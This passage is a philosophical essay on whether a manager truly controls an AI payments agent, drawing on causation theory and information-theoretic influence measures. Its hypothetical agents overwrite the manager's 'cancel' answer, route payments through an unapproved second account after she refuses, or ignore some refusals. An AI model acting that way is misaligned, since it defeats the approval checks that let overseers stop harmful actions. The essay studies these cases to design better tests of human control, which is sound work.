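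The apparent paradox weakens further if "causation" and "influence" apply to different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* uses "causation" for a relation between things like droughts and car crashes, and "influence" for a relation between variables. In this sense, the setting of the supervisor's console influences the payment even on days when he never touches the console. Lewis uses "influence" differently, for a relation between two events that both happened.

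Noordhof's *In defence of influence?* (2001) objects that Schaffer doesn't say whether Bob is a mere bystander or a backup poised to act. If Bob is a bystander, he could have watched differently, with one eye or through binoculars, but operating a switchboard is not a different way of watching, so his watching has no great influence. If he is a backup, it is less strange to call him a cause, since he could have disabled Pam's button or struck first. Lewis seems to avoid Schaffer's objection either way.

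This is a fair defence of a theory about events, but a test of control doesn't have to settle what counts as a variation on watching. It can be based on what the person could have done and what would have followed. The supervisor could have pressed "cancel", whatever else he was doing at the time, so the test should include that option.

It also belongs on the list for a cleaner who happens to be in the control room, but we wouldn't say that the cleaner controls the payments. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person can be in charge without using their power, but only if they know they have it. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) describes an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out but lets him speak freely at election time. The employee says whatever he likes, yet Pettit says the employer's will is "ultimately in charge", because the employee speaks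 only with the employer's permission. Pettit argues that someone who has the means to interfere but doesn't know it is strictly unable to interfere.

Pettit writes about domination, the power to interfere more or less at will in another person's choices, which he regards as an evil. A company that appoints a standby supervisor is deliberately trying to give the supervisor the same power over an AI agent. Pettit also finds a benign use for unexercised power in politics. In the handout for a lecture on democracy, he allows that citizens may control the conduct of government "on an active or standby basis" (Pettit, 2024).

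Standby control leaves little trace. A supervisor who reads every payment and agrees with all of them produces the same record as one who has fallen asleep. The supervisor may also lack the power to intervene at the moment that matters. Noordhof shows how at the end of his article, where he repairs Schaffer's example by making Bob a backup whose buttons all go dead if Pam presses hers at the moment she actually does. Bob can't be a cause of that electrocution, because nothing he tried would have worked. But if he had been watching at a slightly different time, in front of live buttons, he could have changed the shock or stopped it. On Lewis's theory, his watching therefore counts as a cause unless a small difference in timing is too distant an alteration, and elsewhere Lewis needs small differences in timing to count.

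A console has this fault if its "cancel" button stops working while a payment is going through. The supervisor can then control the payments still in the queue but not the one going through. A test of control should therefore be based on what he could have done with the console as it was at the time.

### An agent in the neuroscientist's place

Pam's case resembles a famous earlier one from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1969 that a person can be morally responsible for an action even if he could not have acted differently. In Lewis's retelling, a neuroscientist wants a man, Jones, to behave in a certain way. She can read his brain and predict what he will do if left alone. If she saw that he was about to do something else, she would take over his brain and make him do what she wants. But she sees that Jones will do it anyway, so she does not intervene.

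In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis insists that Jones's initial brain state caused his behaviour, even though it had no influence on it. With any other initial state, the neuroscientist would have stepped in and the behaviour would have been the same. His solution is to let causation run along a chain in which each event influences the next, though the first may not influence the last. This is stepwise influence, and in Jones's case the chain has three members:

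- *C* is Jones's initial brain state.
- *D* is the state of his brain just after the neuroscientist has read it, together with her decision not to intervene.
- *E* is the behaviour she wanted.

*C* influences *D*, because a different initial state would have led to a different reading and a decision to intervene. *D* also influences *E*, because if Jones's brain had been heading for some other behaviour and the neuroscientist had still decided not to intervene, Jones would have done something else. But no initial state of his brain could have produced a variation in *D* that changed his behaviour, since she leaves him alone only when he is going to do what she wants. *C* therefore does not influence *E*, even though *C* influences *D* and *D* influences *E*.

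An AI agent that handles accounts can play the neuroscientist's role. Suppose it aims to pay this invoice in full. It asks the manager what to do and records her answer in an instruction field. At four o'clock, it compares the field with its aim. If they match, it leaves the field alone. Otherwise, it replaces her answer with "pay in full." A minute later, its payment routine carries out the instruction in the field. A badly written rule would have the same effect without any scheming if it treated every unexpected reply as a typing error and replaced it with the default.

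The manager answers "pay in full", and the agent pays. Her answer stayed in the field and the payment routine acted on it, so she is in Jones's position and her answer caused the payment. Her answer is also an actual cause under Halpern's definition, because no payment occurs if we change her answer to "cancel" while holding fixed the fact that the agent did not overwrite the field. But if she really had answered "cancel", the agent would have overwritten her answer and paid.

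This agent behaves just like the indifferent agent and differs only in its internal process. The plain indifferent agent never uses her answer, while the overwriting version uses it whenever it happens to be the right one. This difference determines whether she caused the payment but doesn't affect how much say she had. Pettit's employee is in a similar position, since he can speak as he likes only as long as his employer doesn't mind.

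### Should control run along a chain?

Lewis had a good reason to count stepwise influence as causation, because otherwise he would have had to say that Jones's brain did not cause what Jones did. That reason does not apply to a definition of control. Counting stepwise influence as control would wrongly imply that the manager controlled a payment that she could not have changed, whatever she answered.

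Under a causal test, the manager can even count as having influenced a payment she tried to stop. Lewis discusses cases in which Black makes a move against Red, Red answers with an effective countermove, and Red wins. Black's move caused the countermove, which caused the victory, so Lewis concludes, with some ambivalence, that Black's move caused Red's victory. He defends this by comparing it to the practice of historians, who trace chains of events and know that actions often backfire. Suppose the manager answers "cancel", and the agent responds by paying the supplier from a second account that needs no approval. Her refusal caused the switch of accounts, which caused the payment. Perhaps a historian of the company would be right to list her refusal among the causes, but it would be perverse to count it as an exercise of control over whether the supplier got paid.

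Without the clause, people who work through others can still have control. If the manager tells a clerk what to do and the clerk passes each instruction on to the instructed agent, the agent's action still varies with what she says. Dropping the clause excludes only the cases in which her influence stops before it reaches the agent's action. Even then, she controls something. With the overwriting agent, she determines what the field contains until four o'clock and whether the agent has to overwrite it, but not what the agent pays.

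Noordhof uses the stepwise clause to defend Lewis in Pam's case. In the version where Bob is a backup, Pam's pressing the button affects what Bob sees, because he would see no signal if she didn't press it, and would step in. Schaffer himself insists that Bob's watching influences the electrocution. Together, these two links make Pam's pressing a cause after all. For the version where Bob's own signal is already on its way, a millisecond behind hers, Noordhof replies that a tiny difference in timing is enough for Lewis's definition, though he admits this makes Pam's act barely worth mentioning as a cause.

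He also suggests that, since Lewis was willing to vary Suzy's throw by giving her a heavier rock, perhaps we may vary Pam's act by giving her a button that delivers a larger current. That may be reasonable for causation, but it can't be right for control, because Pam had no such button. Similarly, someone who can only approve a payment doesn't gain control just because the company might have bought software with more options.

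### The Smart Rock

Lewis's defenders find it harder to answer an example that Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, credits to Steve Yablo. Suzy throws an ordinary rock at a bottle, and Billy throws a Smart Rock, which has an onboard computer, sensors and a very fast propulsion system. The Smart Rock is programmed to make sure that the bottle shatters exactly when and how it actually does. Suzy's throw is just right, so the Smart Rock does nothing. If her rock had strayed even slightly at any point, the Smart Rock would have intervened and broken the bottle. Suzy's throw still causes the shattering, even though neither the throw nor anything that happens along her rock's path makes any difference to when or how the bottle breaks. Hall calls Lewis's approach, and others like it, "nonstarters".

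Jovanović, in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, compares this example with Schaffer's and finds that only Hall's succeeds. He agrees with Noordhof about Pam. After the moment when Bob finishes checking her signal and decides to leave it alone, the electrocution depends on a further event, the rest of the signal's journey down the wire. Pam's pressing determines only whether there is a signal, but Jovanović argues that two possibilities are enough when the button allows no more. The neuroscientist's case also has such a moment, after she has read Jones's brain. But the Smart Rock keeps monitoring until the bottle breaks, so no event in between can serve as the middle link of a chain.

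Jovanović considers the objection that even a Smart Rock needs some time to react, so its monitoring must end just before the impact. He answers that an analysis of the concept of causation should work even under different physical laws. That is a reasonable reply in philosophy, but office software runs under the actual laws, so any real monitoring program has a last moment at which it can still intervene. If the payment completes even slightly after that moment, a short chain of stepwise influence will exist.

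This gives another reason to keep the stepwise clause out of a definition of control. Compare an agent that checks the manager's answer once, at four o'clock, with one that keeps checking and correcting the field until the money has gone. With the single check, a chain runs from her answer to the payment. As the gap between the last check and the payment shrinks, the chain shrinks too and in the limit vanishes, but she cannot change the payment in any of these cases.

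The Smart Rock also shows that a person can influence what an agent does without influencing the result. Suzy has complete influence over her own rock, which she could have thrown harder or at a tree, but she can't affect what happens to the bottle. Similarly, suppose the manager uses the instructed agent, and the company also runs a separate program that watches the supplier's account and tops it up so that the full amount has arrived by six. The manager can then influence what the agent does, but not whether the supplier has the full amount by six.

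| The manager's instruction | What the instructed agent does | What the top-up program does | What the supplier has by six |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay in full" | pays in full | nothing | the full amount |
| "Pay half" | pays half | pays the other half | the full amount |
| "Wait" | waits | pays in full | the full amount |
| "Cancel" | cancels | pays in full | the full amount |

She has as much influence over the agent's action as before, but none over the total the supplier receives. The reverse can happen too. The indifferent agent might pay regardless of her answer, while she can call the bank and recall the payment before it settles. She then has influence over whether the supplier keeps the money, but none over what the agent does.

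Anyone who asks whether a person controls an AI therefore has to say which effect they mean. Showing that a manager influences the agent's action is of little use if another program quietly undoes every instruction but one. If both programs belong to a single product, it is natural to treat them as one system and say that the manager controls part of it but not the whole. A vendor could then truthfully advertise the manager's control over the agent without mentioning the lack of control over the whole system.

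### Control without an alternative

Some philosophers would object that all this asks too much of control. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish regulative control, the power to bring about one outcome or another, from guidance control, which needs no alternative outcome. In one of their examples, a learner driver, Sally, steers a dual-control car to the right. Her instructor is happy with that, but would have taken over and steered it to the right if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally has guidance control of the car even though it would have gone right whatever she did.

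On their account, a person has guidance control of an action if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. To test whether it responds to reasons, they set the instructor aside and ask what the same mechanism would have done if there had been good reason to act differently. They use a similar test for events in the outside world. They hold fixed the kind of process that actually led from the person's movements to the result, assume that nothing sets off a rival process, and ask whether different movements would have led to a different result.

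By this standard, the manager whose agent overwrites unwelcome answers may well have guidance control of the payment. She checked the invoice against the order and said "pay in full", and the agent carried out her instruction. The agent did not overwrite her answer, and if it had been unable to do so, a different answer would have led to a different action.

There is a serious argument for describing her case this way. Suppose the invoice was fraudulent and she knew it. "The agent would have paid anyway" is a weak excuse, particularly if she did not know that at the time. Frankfurt's example persuades many people for this reason, and Lewis also concluded from it that causing an action in this way is enough to make it one's own and to make one responsible for it. An account of control that considers only whether the outcome would have varied with her choice cannot explain her guilt.

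A manager can have guidance control of the invoices she accepts without having the control a safeguard is supposed to provide. A company requires her approval so that she can stop the invoices she would refuse, and guidance control of the ones she accepts does not help with that. It is reasonable to ask both whether she is to blame for a payment and whether she could have prevented it, but the answers can differ, since she can be to blame for a payment she had no power to stop.

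Fischer and Ravizza's method also fits some backups better than others. Like the influence test, it asks what would have happened if the person had acted differently, but it sets the backup aside. That makes sense for Sally's instructor, because the question is about Sally and the instructor is not part of her. It makes some sense for the top-up program, if the question is how well the manager controls the accounts agent. But when the agent overwrites the manager's answers, the backup is part of what she is supposed to control. Setting it aside would mean testing her control over the agent by imagining an agent that never overrules her.

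## Is a yes-or-no approval a weaker form of control than an instruction?

An agent that never overrules its manager may still give her very little say in what it does, because an approval button lets her answer only yes or no. An instruction seems to give her more. Explaining what she gains requires an account of causation that compares causes with one another as well as distinguishing them from non-causes. James Woodward has provided an influential one.

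His account is interventionist. It defines causes by the results of interventions, such as the tester's "no" in the approval field. Calcott (2017) reports the central definition in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*. *X* causes *Y* if and only if, in some background circumstances, intervening on *X* and no other variable would change *Y* or how likely its values are. Like Halpern's definition, this definition counts the manager's answer as a cause with the gated and instructed agents but not with the indifferent one. Because it includes changes in likelihood, it also covers the chancy cases that Lewis left out, such as an agent that follows an instruction only most of the time.

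Calcott calls the definition "undemanding" because one change in one set of circumstances is enough. If an agent ignored the manager's answer except on invoices for less than ten pounds, her answer would still count as a cause of what it pays. In 2010, Woodward therefore described three features for comparing causes that meet the definition: stability, proportionality and specificity. Philosophers have mostly discussed them using examples from genetics and development. According to *Causal selection in context* (2025), one reason is that biology is causally complex.

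### Scoring the two agents

A causal relationship is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. In an earlier article, *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006), Woodward claimed that people tend to regard causal claims as defective or nonstandard if they are highly sensitive to circumstances. Suppose "cancel" works only when the company's server isn't busy. The manager's message can then cause a cancellation, but few people would say that she can cancel invoices.

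Proportionality concerns how finely one describes the cause and the effect. A proportional description includes the differences in the cause that matter to the effect and leaves out the rest. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* gives the example of a light bulb and a switch, where one only needs to know whether the switch is on or off. A ten-position dial that lights the bulb in five positions and leaves it dark in the other five gives the same control over the bulb as the switch.

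Specificity concerns how finely the cause can select among states of the effect. Woodward's example is a radio. By turning the tuning dial, a listener can choose among many stations, but the on/off switch only determines whether she hears the station already selected. Ferreira Ruiz (2021), in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, sets out his condition for a specific cause, which has three parts:

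- Many states of the cause each lead to one definite state of the effect.
- Not too many states of the cause lead to the same state of the effect.
- Most states of the effect result from some state of the cause.

In the ideal case, the states match one to one and every state of the effect is within reach.

Woodward took this idea partly from Lewis's notion of influence and partly from the philosopher Kenneth Waters, who had used something similar to compare DNA with RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Changing the DNA sequence can change the resulting RNA in many different ways, whereas changing the enzyme mostly slows or stops the copying. Waters and Woodward, unlike Lewis, use the idea only to compare causes, so Schaffer's story about Pam doesn't count against their view, since her pressing the button can be a cause without being a very specific one.

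To score the accounts agents, suppose the gated agent can plan any of the four actions and asks the manager to approve its plan. It plans to pay this invoice in full.

| Feature | Gated agent | Instructed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stability if the agent's plan changes | "yes" leads to a different action, but a refusal still leads to waiting | each instruction still leads to the same action |
| Stability if the manager's message never arrives | waits, whatever she wrote | pays in full, whatever she wrote |
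| Proportionality | "approved or not" matches "pays or waits", but not the full list of four actions | the four instructions match the four actions |
| Specificity | five possible answers, counting silence, lead to two actions | five possible answers, counting silence, lead to four actions |

The instructed agent comes close to Woodward's ideal of specificity, because only silence and "pay in full" have the same result. With the gated agent, four of the five answers make it wait, and none makes it pay half or cancel.

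Each agent is more stable in some respects. An instruction to pay half has the same result whatever the agent was planning, while the result of a "yes" depends entirely on the plan. But if a "cancel" gets lost, the gated agent still doesn't pay, and the instructed agent does.

Proportionality is more useful for choosing a description than for ranking the agents. If the company put all four buttons on the gated agent's screen, the manager might wrongly believe that she could make it pay half. But a description can also be too coarse. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's account of explanation can recommend explanations at so high a level that they are almost vacuous. Similarly, if the only outcomes listed are "paid" and "not paid", a yes-or-no approval matches them perfectly, but the description leaves out the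 agent's ability to pay half.

### Is a switch the least specific control or the most?

An on/off switch has two positions, and each produces a different result. Woodward uses the switch to illustrate a lack of specificity, even though its positions and results match one-to-one. Ferreira Ruiz explains this by arguing that specificity combines two independent components. Repertoire is the number of states that the cause and the effect can take, and connectedness is how close the relationship between those states is to one-to-one. A switch has low repertoire and high connectedness.

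Ferreira Ruiz illustrates the difference between repertoire and connectedness with a car radio. A dial with twenty positions for twenty stations has a larger repertoire than a dial with four positions for four stations, but the same connectedness. On another twenty-position dial, twelve positions play the same programme of Genesis songs, three play the same country music and five play something different. This dial has lower connectedness than the first. If one cause has more repertoire and another has more connectedness, she sees no general way to say which is more specific. We can treat the components as separate properties, or keep the combined idea and accept that it won't always give a ranking.

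If we count all five of the manager's possible answers and all four of the agent's possible actions, the three accounts agents have the same repertoire and differ only in connectedness, which is highest for the instructed agent and lowest for the indifferent one. If the company instead describes the gated agent by its approval form, which has two answers and two results, the same agent has perfect connectedness but low repertoire.

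To avoid this, a company should list every action the agent could take, including those the form doesn't mention. Connectedness then shows how much of the agent's behaviour the manager controls, while repertoire shows how much behaviour there is to control. For example, a light switch gives someone complete control over a lamp, but the repertoire is small because the lamp can only be on or off.

A cause scores lower on Woodward's connectedness condition if several of its states have the same effect. This matters less for control, because the manager loses nothing by having two ways to get an invoice paid. She does lose some control if one answer can lead to different actions, or if no answer leads to an action she might want.

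### Does approval only permit what the agent has composed?

Even if a switch works perfectly, someone or something else may have determined what it switches on. Biologists make a related distinction between instructive causes, which direct how something develops, and permissive causes, which release a process the cells could already carry out. In 1924, Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells into a salamander egg and produced an embryo with two heads. Biologists at first thought the cluster sent instructions for building the extra head. Later experiments showed that the responding cells could already build one and that the transplant had only triggered the process.

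Woodward suggested that permissive causes are generally less specific than instructive ones. Calcott tested this on an imaginary machine in which a ball enters through one of two slots, bounces off some pins and lands in one of four buckets. He simulated 3,306,664 arrangements of the pins. In one of them, a ball from the first slot always lands in the second bucket, and a ball from the second slot always lands in the third. In another, a ball from the first slot lands in either of the first two buckets, and a ball from the second slot lands in either of the last two. Calcott's measure of specificity, which is in bits, is the same for both arrangements, even though the slot determines the exact bucket only in the first.

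He concluded that low specificity is not enough to make a cause permissive. A permissive cause has few states, but it precisely determines an effect that could have taken more states. It can do this only because the background conditions have already narrowed the possible results. In the machine, the arrangement of the pins narrows them. The pins are the instructive cause because they allow fine control over where each slot leads. His simulated arrangements produced 5,683 different patterns of results for the two slots.

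The manager's approval fits this description of a permissive cause. The agent could take any of four actions, but by forming a plan it has narrowed them to the planned action and waiting. Her answer then determines which of the two occurs. If the agent had planned to pay half, the same "yes" would have led it to pay half. If it had planned to wait, her answer would have made no difference. So when she approves a particular payment, she permits an action that the agent chose.

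Woodward's radio example illustrates the same division of labour. Calcott points out that the dial does nothing when the radio is off, while the switch makes a difference at every position of the dial. Suppose the manager's deputy writes an instruction for each invoice, and the agent carries it out only if the manager approves. The deputy's instruction then works like the dial, and the manager's approval like the switch. In an ordinary approval system, the AI agent has the deputy's role.

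Calcott shows that comparing the two roles by how specific each is for the final action can mislead. By his measure, the radio's dial is more specific than its switch only if there are more than four stations. In the ball machine, the two slots are more specific for the final bucket than the three million arrangements of pins, even though the pins determine where each slot leads. He recommends asking separately what a cause can do against a given background and what determines that background. For the accounts agent, we should ask what the manager's answer can change once there is a plan, and who or what determines the plan.

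The plan may come from the manager herself. Calcott notes that an animal's DNA stays the same while the animal develops but changes over evolutionary time. Similarly, an agent's standing rules may stay the same throughout a working day, though someone wrote them and can revise them. If the manager told the agent last month to pay only half until the goods arrive, she helped to compose every plan she now approves. Each click on "approve" is still permissive, but her earlier rule was instructive. A manager who can't change the agent's rules has only the permissive role.

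Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, objects that Calcott's account relies too heavily on one aspect of Woodward's specificity, and that its notion of precise control partly duplicates something already in Woodward's analysis. According to a review published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Kolja Ehrenstein denies that permissive and instructive causes show that there is more than one kind of causation. Approving and instructing can still differ without being two kinds of causation, because both are causes in Woodward's sense and the agent's action varies with them in different ways.

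A permissive answer can still have extensive effects. In *Coherent Causal Control*, Weber discusses causes that produce a coordinated response in many parts of a living system. Insulin, for example, increases glucose uptake, stimulates the production of glycogen and fatty acids, and inhibits the breakdown of fatty acids. Weber allows that such a cause may have only two settings. Similarly, a single "yes" from the manager might lead the agent to convert currency, pay the supplier, update the accounts and send a receipt.

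Sometimes, however, a cause only starts the process, and the parts then coordinate by adjusting to one another. Weber still counts this as coherent control, but he concedes that it may look more like self-coordination than control by a single factor. An approval that launches twenty well-organised steps has large consequences, but if the agent organised the steps, we can infer little from their number about how much say the manager had.

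### Repeated refusals

A manager who can only say yes or no has more control over an agent that responds to a refusal by proposing another plan. Suppose the agent considers two amounts (all or half), two days (today or Friday) and two bank accounts (current or reserve), which makes eight plans. It offers them one at a time in a fixed order, carries out the first one the manager approves, and waits if she refuses them all. If she knows the order, she can choose any of the eight. To get the sixth plan, for example, she refuses five times and then approves. She can also refuse all eight to make the agent wait, so her yes-or-no answers let her choose among nine outcomes.

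The manager can still choose only among the plans the agent offers. None of the eight plans cancels the invoice, so if it is fraudulent, she can hold up the payment but can't get the invoice cancelled. Adding more combinations of dates and accounts wouldn't solve this problem.

Her position is worse if she doesn't know which plans are coming. If the agent never returns to a plan she has refused, she must decide on the third without knowing whether the fourth will be better. The agent then gains some influence through the order of its offers, since she may tire of refusing and accept an early plan. Also, if she simply refuses to pay the whole amount today from the current account, the agent can't tell whether she objects to the amount, the day or the account. If the agent asked one question about each, she could choose any of the eight plans in three answers. Once she can reply "half, on Friday",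 she is giving instructions.

A recent formal classification of human involvement draws a comparable line. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, represent an AI system as a program that pauses at certain points to get an answer from a person. They call a query "real" only if the person's answer can lead the program to different outputs, and they don't count stopping the program as an output. They illustrate the resulting classes with a route planner:

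- **Trivial monitoring:** the planner suggests one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it.
- **Endpoint action:** the planner offers several routes, and the driver makes the final choice.
- **Involved interaction:** the driver says that she wants to visit her sibling, and the planner asks as many questions as it needs. It may end up suggesting the train or a different day.

A yes-or-no approval at the end of the process is therefore not an endpoint action in their sense. If we count waiting as stopping, the manager only monitors the gated agent, but she takes an endpoint action when she chooses an instruction for the instructed agent. Their boundary between monitoring and endpoint action comes closest to Woodward's contrast between a switch and a dial.

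Chiodo and colleagues also consider a fixed series of questions, which they rank slightly above an endpoint action but below involved interaction. They show that such a series is computationally equivalent to a single choice from a longer list, so the eight offers, with waiting as the last resort, are in effect a menu with nine items. The two formats can still be very different for the person answering. They note that someone might manage twenty yes-or-no questions but not the equivalent list of 2²⁰ options, more than a million.

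If the agent composes a new plan after every refusal and never runs out, the number of real queries has no limit, so Chiodo and colleagues' definition of involved interaction puts the arrangement in their highest class. This is odd, because the manager says only "no" until she finally says "yes", and she still can't get the invoice cancelled if the agent never proposes cancelling it. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction partly because it gives people more opportunities to contribute their own judgements and values. For that purpose, whether the manager can propose a plan of her own matters more than the number of exchanges.

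### The case for the switch

People don't always need a cause to give them fine control. Baxter, in *When Causal Specificity Is Too Much of a Good Thing*, argues that specificity, as philosophers have defined it, is not relevant to explaining loss-of-function studies, in which biologists disable a gene or reduce its activity and observe what changes. In the 2018 symposium *Causal and Informational Specificity in Biological Practice*, Baxter's talk had the subtitle "A Defense of Switch-Like Causal Control".

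A similar defence applies to the manager's approval. If the company wants to prevent harmful payments, she needs to be able to stop the agent's bad actions, but she doesn't have to steer it to the best of the four. A reliable "no" works against any plan the agent submits, including one the system's designers didn't anticipate. Adding an instruction to pay half does not improve this protection. For preventing fraud, the gated agent is better than one that recognises forty instructions but ignores "cancel" one time in ten.

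A veto also requires less knowledge than an instruction. Suppose the manager notices that a supplier's bank details changed just before a large invoice arrived. She can refuse the payment without knowing the correct details, but she would need them to tell the agent where to send the money. Chiodo and colleagues point out that no pattern in a published set of design patterns for human involvement lets a person abort a task instead of correcting it. The person therefore effectively has to be as capable as the AI at the task, when recognising an error might have been enough. They call the use of a power to stop a process trivial monitoring, but acknowledge that this power may have a crucial safety role.

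This defence works only if it is safe for the agent to stop. Waiting usually does little harm when an agent is handling invoices, though a late payment could put a small supplier out of business. A veto also can't prevent a harmful omission. If the agent never proposes paying an honest supplier, the manager can't make it pay by refusing its other plans.

A veto may also come too late if the process continues by default. Chiodo and colleagues classify the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian as a case of trivial monitoring. The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collion but didn't warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before. She had been looking down and took the wheel only 0.02 seconds before impact. She had the power to intervene, but the car didn't need her agreement to keep going. The gated agent is safer in this respect because it needs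 approval to proceed.

Requiring the manager's approval doesn't ensure that she will refuse when she should, even if her refusal would stop the process. Chiodo and colleagues warn that people who can only let a process continue or halt it may be particularly likely to tire, rely too much on the machine and lack the courage to stop it.

A company could also build an agent that waits until it hears from the manager and then carries out whichever of the four instructions she gives. This would combine the instructed agent's range of actions with the gated agent's safe response to silence. But every invoice would have to wait for her, including the many she would have paid in full anyway.

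## How can a person's influence over an agent be measured?

One way to measure a manager's influence is to count the actions she can bring about, which is four with the instructed agent and two with the gated agent. This works well if the agent always responds to an answer in the same way. But suppose a gated agent ignores one refusal in five and pays anyway. The manager can still get two actions from it, but she has less say over which one occurs, and the count doesn't show how much less. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to study communication, provides a way to measure her influence over such an agent.

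### Entropy and mutual information

Imagine someone trying to predict what the agent will do with an invoice. Information theory assigns an action of probability *p* a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits. An action with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, and an action with a probability of one quarter carries two. Entropy is the average surprise over all the possible actions *y*:

$$H(Y) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(y)}$$

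If an agent is equally likely to take any of four actions, the entropy is 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which action it took. If the agent pays in full 70% of the time and takes each of the other three actions 10% of the time, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits, because guessing that it paid in full will usually be right. If it always pays in full, the entropy is zero.

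Now suppose the predictor learns the manager's answer, *X*. The conditional entropy, *H*(*Y* | *X*), is the average uncertainty that remains about the action. Mutual information is the amount by which the answer reduces the uncertainty:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

The second form divides the probability of each action given each answer by the action's overall probability, then averages the logarithms of these ratios over all combinations of answer and action. The major's score of 1.17 for the corporal's shot was one of these logarithms.

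Mutual information is symmetric. We learn exactly as much about the action from the answer as we learn about the answer from the action, so we can't tell from the number alone which of them affects the other, or whether either does.

### Why the company's records are not enough

Suppose the indifferent agent shows the manager its plan, she repeats the plan back as her instruction, and the agent carries it out. If its plans divide evenly among the four actions, her answers and its actions have 2 bits of mutual information, the maximum possible, even though she has no influence. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) gives this as the basic reason not to use mutual information as a general measure of causal strength. A common cause, here the agent's plan, can produce mutual information between two variables when neither influences the other.

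Simoes (2024) warns that selection bias can mislead in the same way. If the accounts department moves every payment that contradicted the manager's answer to a disputes folder, an auditor who sees only the main file will find that every payment matches the manager's answer, no matter how often the agent ignored the manager.

Records can also hide influence. Suppose half of a supplier's invoices are for £1,000 and the other half are for £2,000 because they bill a £1,000 order twice. The manager always notices the double billing, so she answers "pay in full" to the first kind and "pay half" to the second. The instructed agent obeys, and the supplier gets £1,000 every time. The amount never varies, so it has no mutual information with her answers. Yet if someone had swapped her answers, the supplier would have received £500 for some invoices and £2,000 for others. Janzing and colleagues describe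 a logic circuit with the same structure, in which an input has one bit of influence on an output that never changes.

The solution is for a tester to choose the answers. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed measuring Woodward's specificity as the mutual information between interventions on a cause and the resulting effect. In the office, the tester enters randomly chosen answers in the approval field and notes what the agent does. If *q*(*x*) is how often the tester enters answer *x*, and *P*(*y* | do(*x*)) is the probability that the agent then takes action *y*, the manager's influence is

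$$\sum_x q(x) \sum_y P(y \mid do(x))\,\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'} q(x')\,P(y \mid do(x'))}$$

This formula replaces the manager's answers in the earlier one with the tester's. Because the agent's plan no longer affects what goes into the field, any remaining association must come from the answer. The manager who copies the agent's plan scores 0 bits with the indifferent agent and 2 bits with the instructed agent, although the company's records look the same in both cases.

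Griffiths and colleagues applied their measure to a simple model of how cells produce messenger RNA, and so quantified the kind of comparison Waters had made between DNA and other factors. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen have since drawn on this work to define "causal entropy" and "causal information gain" for research on interpretable machine learning.

### Scores for the agents

To score the agents, suppose the tester enters each answer on a short list equally often.

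| Agent | Answers on the list | Uncertainty about the action | Uncertainty left once the answer is known | Manager's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed agent | four instructions | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Gated agent | approve, refuse | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Gated agent that ignores one refusal in five | approve, refuse | 0.97 bits | 0.36 bits | 0.61 bits |
| Indifferent agent | four instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

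The third agent pays after every approval and after a fifth of the refusals. Half the answers are refusals, so 60% of the tests end in payment, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. No uncertainty remains after an approval, but 0.72 bits remain after a refusal, when the chance of payment is one in five. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.36 bits, and subtracting this from 0.97 gives 0.61 bits.

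The agent disobeys in only one test in ten, but the manager loses almost two-fifths of her influence. She would still have 0.96 bits if the agent ignored one refusal in a hundred, and 0.31 bits if it ignored half of them.

These scores depend on the tester's list, even when the agent stays the same. If the tester gives the ordinary gated agent all four instructions, three of them act as refusals, so the agent pays in only a quarter of the tests and its score falls from 1 bit to 0.81. If the tester adds silence to the instructed agent's list, its score falls from 2 bits to 1.92, because two of the five answers now lead to payment in full. Griffiths and colleagues show that this dependence is unavoidable, because the specificity of a cause is not well defined until one assigns probabilities to its possible states. The choice of probabilities matters most for a manager who nearly always approves.

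One way to avoid choosing the frequencies is to use whichever ones give the highest score. This maximum is called the channel capacity, and engineers use it to measure how much information a communication line can carry. The gated agent then scores 1 bit regardless of how many ways of refusing are on the list, and the instructed agent scores 2 bits whether or not silence is included. The agent that ignores one refusal in five scores 0.62 bits. Researchers who study artificial agents use the same quantity, called "empowerment", to measure how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses.

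Janzing and colleagues say that mutual information measures factual influence and channel capacity measures potential influence. They prefer mutual information because channel capacity can depend on inputs that rarely or never occur, whose effects are hard to estimate from limited data. Potential influence seems closer to what a company wants from a safeguard, since a veto has value even in a month when no one uses it. But channel capacity counts too much as potential influence. If an agent cancels payments only when it receives a forty-character code, channel capacity includes that response in the manager's influence even if no one has told her the code.

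### Two approvers

Definitions of causation are hard to apply when a manager and her deputy can each approve a payment alone. To measure the manager's influence, a tester can enter "approve" and "refuse" equally often on her behalf. Her influence score then depends on what the deputy does. The table covers this case and that of a company that requires both signatures.

| Whose answers the tester varies | What the deputy does | Either approval is enough | Both approvals are needed |
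|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's | always approves | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Manager's | always refuses | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Manager's | approves at random, and the score ignores his answer | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Manager's | approves at random, and the score takes his answer into account | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Both | approves at random | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |

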